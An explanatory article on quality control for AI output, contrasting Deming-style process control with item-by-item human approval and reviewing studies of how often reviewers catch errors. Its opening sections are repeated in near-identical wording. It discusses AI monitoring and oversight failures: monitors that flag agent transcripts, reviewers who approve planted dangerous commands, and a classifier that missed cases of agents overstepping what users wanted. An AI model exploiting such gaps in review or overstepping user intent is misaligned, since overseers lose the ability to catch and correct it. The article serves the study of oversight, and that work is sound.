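# Process-level quality control and item-by-item human review of AI output

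## What does it mean to control the process instead of checking each output?

An organisation that uses AI to write text, produce code or make decisions in large numbers needs a way to limit errors. It can have a person accept or reject every output before it takes effect (item-by-item approval), or it can measure how the system behaves over time, usually from a sample of outputs, and correct the causes of error (process control). Process control began in manufacturing about a hundred years ago. People who write about AI now often borrow the idea, though not always the same part of it, so this section describes the factory version first.

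### From final inspection to the control chart

In the early 1920s Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone companies, controlled quality by inspecting finished goods and removing defective ones. On 16 May 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell system, wrote a short memorandum proposing a different approach. It contained a sketch of a modern control chart, according to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, part of the US standards agency's online handbook. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that normal variation rarely crosses, so a point outside them is a reason to investigate the process. Shewhart developed the method at Bell Laboratories and published it as a book in 1931.

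The chart shifted the decision from what to do with a single telephone to whether to leave the production line alone. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, from the company's 1956 quality control handbook, assigns the two jobs to different departments. Operators check the process at regular intervals and act on it, while inspectors examine a specific quantity of product and decide what happens to it.

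Two of Shewhart's colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, developed a statistical method for inspection called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch based on a sample from it. The US military used it for bullets in the Second World War because a bullet can't be used after it has been tested. In an example from Western Electric, the inspector draws 100 pieces and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. About 80% of the product is accepted when 4% of it is defective, and about 20% is accepted when 8% is defective. Chance has a large effect on each decision, so a rejected batch may be no worse than an accepted one.

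People confuse acceptance sampling with process control because both draw random samples, but their purposes differ. Acceptance sampling is meant to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* warns that estimating the batch's quality is not the method's main purpose.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked with Shewhart and lectured to Japanese managers from 1950, summed up the shift to process control in the third of his fourteen points for management. As quoted in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, it opens with "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and urges managers to build quality into the product from the start, so that they no longer need mass inspection. Deming meant the points for service businesses as well as factories, so they are also useful when the product is a letter or an answer.

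Advocates of process control still saw a need for inspection. Western Electric held that a company could reduce inspection but never eliminate it, because somebody other than the maker has to stand in for the user. It accepted full inspection for new or very small production runs, and for requirements so critical that a defect could injure someone. Baudin (2012) points out in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that Deming also made exceptions for products such as integrated circuits, where nobody knew how to build the quality in, and counted bank paperwork among the activities in which mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable".

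### Two kinds of variation

Shewhart's method is based on a distinction between two sources of variation, which Mohammed (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains with handwriting. If you write the letter "a" seven times with the same hand, pen and paper, the letters will differ slightly. Nothing in particular went wrong with the worst one; the differences come from a common cause, the variation built into a stable process. If you then write an eighth letter with your other hand, it will look plainly different because it has a special cause, a change in the process.

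The two call for different remedies. The eighth letter is worth investigating, because doing so reveals that the hand was the cause. Investigating the first seven is wasted effort. Mohammed calls it a fundamental mistake to rank them and try to learn from the best, since the same conditions produced them all. Getting neater letters requires changing a major part of the process, for instance by typing them. A better pen would make little difference, because the hand limits the result.

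A manager who mistakes common-cause variation for a special cause will adjust the process after every defect, which Deming called tampering and which tends to make the variation worse. If the manager instead dismisses a special cause as noise, the fault goes uncorrected. Western Electric gives the example of a process that should produce 2% defective product but produces 12% because of carelessness. Running the process properly removes the extra ten percentage points. The process will still produce 2% defective product, so the company must either redesign it or keep sorting out the defects.

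A process can therefore be "in control", meaning stable, and still produce more errors than anyone should accept.

### What the process is when an AI system does the work

In this invented example, a company's AI assistant drafts 10,000 replies to customers a day. Normally, 2% of the drafts contain a material error, such as a wrong refund amount or a promise that company policy does not allow. Each of these drafts is a defect, meaning an output that fails a written standard, and a defect that reaches the customer is an escape. Each day the company randomly selects 200 replies, called the audit sample, for careful grading by a person or model, called the grader. The company does not know the true defect rate and estimates it from its audit samples.

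The process here is everything that produces a reply, or the AI pipeline for short. Each part of it can change, sometimes without anyone at the company deciding that it should:

- The model: the supplier replaces one version with another.
- The instructions: someone adds a line about tone, and the assistant starts apologising for faults the company did not commit.
- The retrieved documents: the returns policy changes but the old page stays in the search index.
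- The tools: the order database begins to send back dates in a new format.
- The serving software: an update cuts long messages short before the model receives them.
- The incoming requests: a product recall brings questions that no customer asked last month.

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), a research note on AI-written software, gives a similar list: model, configuration, context, harness (the software that coordinates the model and its tools), tools, dependencies and human interventions. Human interventions are easy to forget, but if staff edit drafts before sending them, they are part of the process, and a new shift rota can change the error rate just as a new model can.

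Camargo also explains that the pipeline is worth examining because reviewing one output gives evidence about that output, while learning about future outputs requires looking at repeated runs.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

Under item-by-item approval, a member of staff reads each of the 10,000 drafts and sends or rejects it. This is the only one of the three arrangements in which a person can stop each bad reply before it reaches the customer. The reviewer may also notice a problem that no written standard mentions, such as a customer who is clearly in distress. However, the comparison with the other arrangements depends heavily on how often reviewers actually catch errors. The number of rejections is also a poor measure of the assistant's quality, because a fall could mean either that the assistant has improved or that the reviewers have grown tired.

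In automated inspection, software, often a second AI model, checks each draft before it goes out. It can apply the same test to all 10,000 drafts without creating a backlog. Baudin writes that in manufacturing, human inspection is prone to error, and to diluted responsibility when several inspectors share the work, while well-calibrated test equipment gives consistent results. Whether those results are relevant still depends on the people who programmed the tests. A checking model that hasn't been given the new returns policy will consistently pass replies that misstate it.

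This second arrangement still inspects individual items, though people often call it "monitoring" and so mistake it for process control. AI companies already use it on a far larger scale than approval. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, drawing on Anthropic's published figures for its internal AI agents, that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people read about 50 of those. By the same calculation, people review about 0.0001% of the activity or less. Reading flagged transcripts shows what kind of thing the monitor catches, but measuring how much it misses requires someone to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

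Process control begins with that random draw. The company grades its 200 replies, charts the daily share with material errors, and investigates when the share changes. It can then see when the assistant has got worse, even in ways that reviewers and checking software missed, provided the grader can recognise the errors. But this does not protect customers from individual bad replies, because most replies never enter the sample. If the company audits after sending, it finds even the sampled errors too late for the customers who received them.

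The arrangements work well together as long as their figures are kept separate. *CARE* (2026) describes a production customer-service system that gives each mode of inspection its own queue and its own denominator, so that nobody can report the hits from a diagnostic screen as the confirmed failure rate. A checker that selects suspicious replies will find a high share of bad ones among them, but that share doesn't measure the failure rate across the 10,000.

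If AI software reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, hospitals lose the discrepancy audits they used to run on radiologists' reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software has passed as normal. Radiologists would then audit the software's performance instead of clearing each patient's X-ray.

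### Who wants to carry Deming's point over to AI, and why

Most of the pressure to stop checking each output comes from software, where AI agents now write code faster than people can read it. One programmer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another described a backlog of changes waiting for review. Morris (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, concludes in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that people who insist on inspecting every line become the bottleneck, and would move them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". When developers dislike a piece of code, those in the loop fix it themselves, while those on the loop change the specifications, checks and guidance that led the agent to write it.

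Pennarun (2026), who runs the networking company Tailscale, cites Deming in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*. Pennarun starts from the rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten, and acknowledges that it has no theory behind it. An AI that writes a fix in three minutes instead of thirty saves little time if the reviewer still takes five hours to get to it. Pennarun also argues that a reviewer who catches a mistake and quietly fixes it leaves its cause in place. Pennarun therefore wants reviewers to work at making whole classes of their own comments unnecessary, as automatic formatting tools did for complaints about whitespace. The essay's claim that Toyota eliminated its inspection phase entirely is too simple, since Baudin observes that even the best carmakers test every engine before assembly. Pennarun does, however, warn against dropping review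 with nothing to replace it.

Informal review also measures nothing, according to *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026). When developers look at whatever catches their eye, nobody knows what fraction of the output they covered or what defect rate they were seeing, so the rate could double next month without anyone noticing. A manager who asks whether the team reviews enough can't get an answer, because the team has never defined "enough." I don't see this problem with a random sample, because its coverage is known by design.

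## What does it mean to control the process instead of checking each output?

An organisation that uses AI to produce text, code or decisions in large numbers needs a way to limit errors. It can have a person accept or reject every output before it takes effect, which is item-by-item approval. Or it can use process control, which means measuring how the system behaves over time, usually from a sample of outputs, and correcting the causes of errors. Process control began in manufacturing about a hundred years ago. People who write about AI now often borrow the idea, but they don't all borrow the same part of it, so this section describes the factory version first.

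### From final inspection to the control chart

In the early 1920s Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone companies, maintained quality by inspecting finished goods and removing the defective ones. Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell system, proposed a different approach in a short memorandum on 16 May 1924. It included a sketch of a modern control chart, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, part of an online handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. Such a chart plots a measured quantity over time, with limits that normal variation rarely crosses. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate the process. Shewhart developed the method further at Bell Laboratories and published a book on it in 1931.

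The chart changed the decision from what to do with a single telephone to whether to leave the production line alone. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, from its 1956 quality control handbook, assigns these two jobs to different departments. Operators check the process at regular intervals and act on the process, while inspectors examine a specific quantity of product and decide what happens to it.

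Two of Shewhart's colleagues, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, developed a statistical method of inspection called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch based on a sample from it. The US military used it for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Western Electric gives an example in which the inspector draws 100 pieces and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective. When 4% of the product is defective, about 80% of batches are accepted; at 8%, about 20% are. Whether any one batch is accepted depends heavily on chance, so a rejected batch may be no worse than an accepted one.

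People confuse acceptance sampling with process control because both use random samples, but their purposes differ. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, inspectors use acceptance sampling mainly to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, rather than to estimate its quality.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked with Shewhart and lectured to Japanese managers from 1950, summed up this shift in the third of his fourteen points for management. In the wording of the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, it begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and goes on to urge managers to build quality into the product from the start, so that they no longer need mass inspection. The points cover service businesses as well as factories, so they are also useful to anyone whose product is a letter or an answer.

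Controlling the process still leaves a need for some inspection. Western Electric held that a company could reduce inspection but never eliminate it, because somebody other than the maker has to stand in for the user. It accepted full inspection for new or very small production runs, and for requirements so critical that a defect could injure someone. Deming also made exceptions, and he used a cost rule to decide when to inspect everything. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, notes that Deming exempted products such as integrated circuits, where nobody knew how to build the quality in, and counted bank paperwork among the activities in which mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable".

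### Two kinds of variation

Shewhart's method is based on a distinction between two sources of variation, which Mohammed (2024) explains with handwriting in *Statistical Process Control*. If you write the letter "a" seven times with the same hand, pen and paper, the letters will differ slightly. These differences have a common cause, the variation built into a stable process, so nothing in particular went wrong with the worst letter. An eighth "a" written with the other hand will look plainly different, and that difference has a special cause, the change of hand.

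The two need different remedies. Investigating the eighth letter would reveal the hand as the cause, but investigating the differences among the first seven would be wasted effort. Mohammed calls it a fundamental mistake to rank those seven and try to learn from the best, since the same conditions produced all of them. Making the letters neater requires changing a major part of the process, for instance by typing them. A better pen would make little difference, because the hand limits the result.

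A manager who treats common-cause variation as special will adjust the process after every defect, which Deming called tampering and which tends to make the variation worse. The opposite mistake, treating a special cause as noise, leaves a fault uncorrected. Western Electric gives the example of a process that should turn out 2% defective product but turns out 12% because of carelessness. Running the process properly removes the extra ten percentage points. The remaining 2% occurs even when the process is run properly, so the company must either improve the process or keep sorting out the defective product.

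A process can be "in control", meaning stable, and still produce more errors than anyone should accept.

### What the process is when an AI system does the work

In this invented example, a company's AI assistant drafts 10,000 replies to customers a day. Normally, 2% of the drafts contain a material error, such as a wrong refund amount or a promise that company policy does not allow. Such a draft is a defect, meaning an output that fails a written standard, and a defect that reaches the customer is an escape. Each day, a person or model called the grader carefully judges a random audit sample of 200 replies. The company does not know the true defect rate and can only estimate it from these samples.

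The process here is everything that produces a reply, or the AI pipeline for short. Each part of it can change, sometimes without anyone at the company deciding that it should:

- The model: the supplier replaces one version with another.
- The instructions: someone adds a line about tone, and the assistant starts apologising for faults the company did not commit.
- The retrieved documents: the returns policy changes but the old page stays in the search index.
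- The tools: the order database begins to send back dates in a new format.
- The serving software: an update cuts long messages short before they reach the model.
- The incoming requests: a product recall brings questions that no customer asked last month.

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), a research note on AI-written software, gives a similar list: model, configuration, context, harness (the software that coordinates the model and its tools), tools, dependencies and human interventions. Human interventions are easy to forget, but staff who edit drafts before sending them are part of the process, so a new shift rota can change the error rate just as a new model can.

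Camargo also explains why it helps to examine the pipeline. Reviewing one output gives evidence about that output, but learning about future outputs requires looking at repeated runs.

### Three arrangements that people confuse

Under item-by-item approval, a staff member reads each of the 10,000 drafts and sends or rejects it. Only this arrangement has a person judge every reply before it reaches a customer. The reviewer may also notice a problem that no written standard covers, such as a customer who is evidently in distress. Reviewers can still miss errors, and much of the comparison with process-level control depends on how often they catch them. Approval is also a poor way to measure the assistant's quality, because a fall in rejections could mean either that the assistant has improved or that the reviewers have grown tired.

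Automated inspection uses software, often a second AI model, to check each draft before it goes out. It can apply the same test to all 10,000 without creating a long queue. Baudin writes that in manufacturing, human inspection is prone to error, and responsibility can be diluted when a product passes several inspections, while well-calibrated test equipment gives consistent results. Whether those results are relevant still depends on the people who programmed the tests. A checking model that uses the old returns policy, for example, will pass every reply that repeats it.

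This second arrangement is still inspection of items, though it passes for process control because people often call it "monitoring". AI companies already use it on a far larger scale than approval. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's published figures that people review about 0.0001% or less of the activity of its internal AI agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of that activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Staff who read flagged transcripts learn what kind of thing the monitor catches, but to learn how much it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

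In process control, the company grades a random sample of 200 replies each day, charts the share with material errors, and investigates when that share changes. It can then see that the assistant has got worse, even in ways that reviewers and checking software have both missed, provided the grader can recognise the errors. But process control doesn't protect customers from individual bad replies. Most replies are never sampled, and if the company audits after sending, it finds even the sampled errors too late for the customers who received them.

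The arrangements work well together as long as their results are counted separately. *CARE* (2026) describes a production customer-service system in which each mode of inspection has its own queue and its own denominator, so that nobody can report the hits from a diagnostic screen as a confirmed failure rate. A checker that looks for suspicious replies will find a high share of bad ones among those it selects, and the company would be wrong to treat that share as the failure rate for all 10,000 replies.

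If AI software reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, hospitals lose the discrepancy audits they have relied on. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software has passed as normal. They would then be auditing the software instead of clearing each patient's X-ray.

### Who wants to carry Deming's point over to AI, and why

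Much of the pressure to control the process comes from software development, where AI agents now write code faster than people can read it. One programmer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, concludes that people who insist on inspecting every line become the bottleneck. Morris would move them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Developers on the loop respond to code they dislike by changing the specifications, checks and guidance that led the agent to write it, whereas developers in the loop fix the code itself.

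Pennarun (2026), who runs the networking company Tailscale, draws on Deming in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*. The essay starts from a rule of thumb, which Pennarun admits has no theory behind it, that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten. An AI that writes a fix in three minutes instead of thirty saves little time if the reviewer still takes five hours to get to it. By the time a reviewer catches a mistake, its cause has already occurred, and a review that only fixes the mistake leaves that cause in place. Pennarun therefore wants reviewers to make whole classes of their own comments unnecessary, as automatic formatting tools did for complaints about whitespace. The essay's claim that Toyota eliminated its inspection phase entirely is too simple, since Baudin observes that even the best manufacturers test every engine before assembly. Pennarun does, however,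 warn against dropping review without replacing it.

*Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) makes a different complaint, that informal review measures nothing. When developers check whatever catches their eye, nobody knows what fraction of the output they covered or what defect rate they were seeing, so the rate could double the next month unnoticed. Reviewing a random sample of known size solves this problem. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes an even more literal borrowing in medicine, a proposal by Feng and colleagues to track a medical AI system's inputs, its target variables and the relationship between them, with statistical limits to define the normal range.

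The most sweeping version of this argument is *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform. It classes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluation suites and output filters as inspection, and expects them to fail because AI reaches users too fast, in too many situations, with inner workings too opaque to inspect. It proposes stabilising the model's internal states with a product that its author's own team is developing. The post repeats Deming's argument against relying on inspection but offers no equivalent of Shewhart's control chart for measuring the process. It is also at least partly wrong to class evaluations as inspection, since a test that estimates how often a system fails measures the process, and process control cannot start without such a measurement. Remy Wehrung, commenting on the post, replied that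 mature high-stakes industries end up layering design, monitoring and oversight, which fits the factory record better.

These are mostly arguments from analogy, and Camargo says that the note reports no new empirical results. The bottleneck argument is the strongest, but it shows only that reading every output is slow or impossible at high volume. It leaves open whether a chart would catch the failures a reader would have caught.

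The analogy also requires two things. The first is a measurable defect, meaning that graders can use a written standard to decide, with reasonable agreement, whether an output fails. This takes some work in customer service. *CARE* reports hard business violations, such as an invalid action, separately from soft qualities like empathy, and does not let pleasant language offset an invalid action in a combined score. In the example of the 10,000 replies, "material error" has to be a hard category too. If graders start marking down brusque replies, the chart will move even though the pipeline hasn't changed.

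The second is a reasonably stable process, since a chart compares today with a baseline period of normal running. Ten thousand replies a day to broadly similar questions come close to what Shewhart had in mind, but a week of unrelated programs from a coding agent does not. Camargo cautions that such programs are not a homogeneous production batch just because they share a generator. The point about scale in *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* is a problem for both inspection and process control. If users keep bringing requests that the developers never imagined, inspectors cannot test for them in advance, and last month's error rate is a poor guide to them.

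## How many errors does a person approving each output catch?

Item-by-item approval protects customers only if reviewers notice the defects in a draft. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of defects they catch, and their false rejection rate is the share of sound outputs they mark as defective. Researchers have found detection rates of about 85% among trained factory inspectors and about 14% among people approving the actions of an AI agent.

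### Trained inspectors in a factory

Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015) reports an experiment with 82 inspectors who check parts for American nuclear weapons. They inspected 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little better than the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones.

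These inspectors had advantages that many reviewers lack. According to See's 2014 slides, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, participants needed at least a year of on-the-job inspection experience, and they trained on the task until they reached 90% accuracy. They then spent about a minute on each part, a small foil tab. Even so, accuracy in the early data ranged from about 10% to about 90% depending on the type of defect, so a good average can hide a type of defect that most inspectors miss. The complete data showed that having a second inspector re-examine the parts the first felt unsure about was neither effective nor efficient, although the early data had suggested it might help.

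If the reviewers of the 10,000 customer replies did as well as See's inspectors, they would catch 170 of the 200 defective drafts and miss 30. They would also reject 3,430 of the 9,800 sound drafts, so only about one in 21 rejected drafts would be defective. At a minute per draft, the reading would take 167 hours a day, a full day's work for about 21 people. The company would want its reviewers to reject fewer drafts and read faster, and both changes tend to let more defects through.

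Such a high false rejection rate is unusual. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a 2017 panel paper by See, Drury and colleagues, gives typical inspection error rates of 20% to 30%, with misses much more common than false alarms. Error rates as low as one in a thousand occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject decisions. Drury adds that where a factory expects only one defective part in a million, human inspection becomes ineffective and manufacturers rely on process control instead.

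### People approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to prompt users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic switched the default on several subscription plans to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. The company published the tests behind this decision in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

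For the main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were studying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

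The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed about the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people and don't track whether any individual got worse.

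The design has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were obvious. Each person had only one trial, which gives little evidence of how consistent any one reviewer is. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its announcement gives no false rejection rate for either the testers or the check in this experiment.

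An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the classifier's error rates on real work. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The 17% is a rough figure because there were so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic concedes in the same post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in both posts it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

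The classifier performed best in this experiment, and it was a form of automated inspection because it judged each command before it ran. The result is strong evidence that routine human approval can be weak, but it is no evidence that process control would have done better.

If the reviewers of the customer replies did no better than these testers, they would catch 27 of the 200 defective drafts each day and miss the other 173. Reading a letter differs from approving a computer command, so this example illustrates how bad approval can get and is not a forecast.

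Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier post. Because most prompts are harmless, a high approval rate alone is very weak evidence that reviewers aren't reading, though people often cite it as proof. A perfect reviewer of the customer replies would approve 98% of them. To distinguish a careful reviewer with little to reject from a careless one, you need planted errors or some other independent record of which outputs were bad.

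### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason reviewers miss defects is that defects are usually rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a single session and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

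The later session took place in a laboratory, where no patient depended on the answer, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But if anything, radiologists would probably take more care with patients they believe are real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled one, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals showed no clear difference from novices. Most of the experiments on rare targets used rates of 2% to 5%, which includes the 2% defect rate of the customer replies, but participants searched images rather than checking text.

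Feedback after every decision made the reluctance stronger, probably because it mostly confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers at work often get no such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate their reluctance. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to mitigate. A company can at least measure it by planting known errors among the drafts.

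Reviewers catch fewer errors as they tire. See and Drury's panel paper recommends limiting continuous visual inspection to two hours. Anthropic's testers did badly after 50 prompts, and someone reading one customer reply a minute would pass that number within the first hour. However, that experiment can't separate tiredness from habit, because a tester who has approved 50 prompts has also learned that prompts are nearly always harmless. The panel paper also warns that when a machine takes over the search for defects, the inspector can become a passive supervisor, with worse lapses of attention.

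Reviewers may also show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. One of the experiments it cites, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the answers by hand to control the errors. Participants saw each answer next to the table it came from, with the rules for a correct answer on the same screen.

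Four of the seven answers that counted towards the results were wrong, so rarity can't explain the misses here. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. This suggests that reviewers of the customer replies would catch a mistyped refund amount more often than a refund that company policy doesn't allow.

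Participants with favourable attitudes towards AI accepted more wrong answers, and sceptical participants were more accurate overall. Seeing three wrong answers at the start did not make people more suspicious of later ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% did not improve performance either, though it may have been too small to matter.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked an answer as wrong, and those participants marked fewer answers as wrong. The Safety Report correctly cites this as evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting an AI, but it omits that the effort also discouraged them from "correcting" answers that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though a statistical model that adjusted for other differences found no change in accuracy. So a more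 burdensome form lets more defects through but does not necessarily produce worse decisions overall. For the company sending refunds, a missed defect may cost far more than a needless rejection.

In ordinary approval work, checking a refund means opening the order, finding the current policy and calculating the amount, while clicking "approve" takes a second. Many Claude Code users avoid even that click. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

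Reviewers who make the effort can still make mistakes because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two studies in which people answered hard two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants had help from an AI that was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was usually but not always right.

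In one study, 192 people who could question GPT-3.5 freely before answering got 71% right. In the other, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and researched it online for about 20 minutes. They got 74% right, or 73% if they also received research tips written by the AI. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%. The participants overturned some wrong answers, but they overturned at least as many right ones. After their research, they were also more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

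Both models are now old. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would probably be harder for a non-expert to spot. Seeing the AI's answer may also make some people less accurate. In the second study, ten people researched the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. With only ten people, this could easily be chance.

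In a study of 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found that reviewing an AI's labels can also shift the labels people give in subjective tasks. A reviewer deciding whether a reply is polite enough faces the same risk.

### Where human judgement holds up better

Much of this evidence comes from paid participants with no stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that, in the studies it covers, automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that resembled their real job. The results from Anthropic's testers and Recchia's freelancers may therefore not apply directly to experienced customer service staff. However, the radiologists in the mammography study were experts doing their actual job, and they still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

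People also don't simply defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI help. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and AI advice led them to correct their own mistake in another 29. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to more than 7% of the wrong advice they received.

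In both experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. An approver usually starts from the AI's finished draft and has no earlier opinion to defend. The low rates of deference in these studies therefore support having reviewers decide first, where practical, more than they support approval as companies normally run it.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's own figures. This is more direct evidence that users don't simply approve whatever the agent proposes. Plans come up less often than permission requests, are written for a person to read, and set the direction of the work that follows. The 39% isn't an error detection rate, since a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want.

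In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for human decision points. They had AI agents carry out 280 social science research projects, from choosing a question to drafting a paper, and three experts judged the results. In the full version of their system, fixed computer code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. In the baseline version, the same AI model did all the work and moved between stages without human approval.

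| Experiment | Arrangement | Runs | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, four datasets | No fixed code, no human approval | 100 | 72% |
| Main, four datasets | Fixed code and human approval | 100 | 16% |
| Follow-up, two datasets | No fixed code, no human approval | 20 | 70% |
| Follow-up, two datasets | Human approval only | 20 | 45% |
| Follow-up, two datasets | Fixed code only | 20 | 35% |
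| Follow-up, two datasets | Fixed code and human approval | 20 | 20% |

In the main experiment, the full system had a lower failure rate on all four datasets. The rate fell from 64% to 12% on UK Biobank, a large collection of British health data, from 72% to 16% on a Chinese nutrition survey, and from 64% to 20% on a survey of older Chinese adults. The largest fall, from 88% to 16%, was on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, the dataset that appears least often in published research. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human oversight helps most where the material is least familiar to the model, but four datasets are too few to confirm this.

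The fixed code changed at the same time as human approval, so the whole fall from 72% to 16% cannot be credited to the people approving outputs. Only the follow-up isolates the effect of human approval. There, the failure rate fell with human approval from 70% to 45% in runs without fixed code, and from 35% to 20% in runs with it. Overall, 21 of the 40 runs without human approval failed, compared with 13 of the 40 with it. That is a worthwhile improvement if it is real, but with so few runs it could be due to chance. Fixed code alone did at least as well as human approval alone.

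Even in the full system, 35% of runs fell short of the experts' standard for a credible method of establishing cause and effect, so the 16% doesn't mean that the other 84% of projects were good. Some runs also ended with a person refusing to approve publication, so part of the benefit came from stopping bad studies rather than producing better ones. When a company approves letters to customers, it does so mainly to stop the bad ones.

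### What approval needs in order to work

The number of decisions probably matters most. People in Zhu's system had to make three decisions per project, whereas Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. The difference between plans and single permissions and the lower detection rate late in a session also support this. None of these comparisons isolates the number of decisions, but together they make a good case for asking people to approve a few consequential things.

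Reviewers also need enough time, though extra time has mixed effects. In Beck's experiment, people who took longer caught more errors once the analysis allowed for other differences between them, but they also objected to more correct answers. See and Drury's panel paper describes the same trade-off in factories, where inspectors miss defects if they have too little time and raise false alarms if they have too much. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes per question and still did no better than blind acceptance. More time mainly helps reviewers who know the subject or can check the answer against something reliable.

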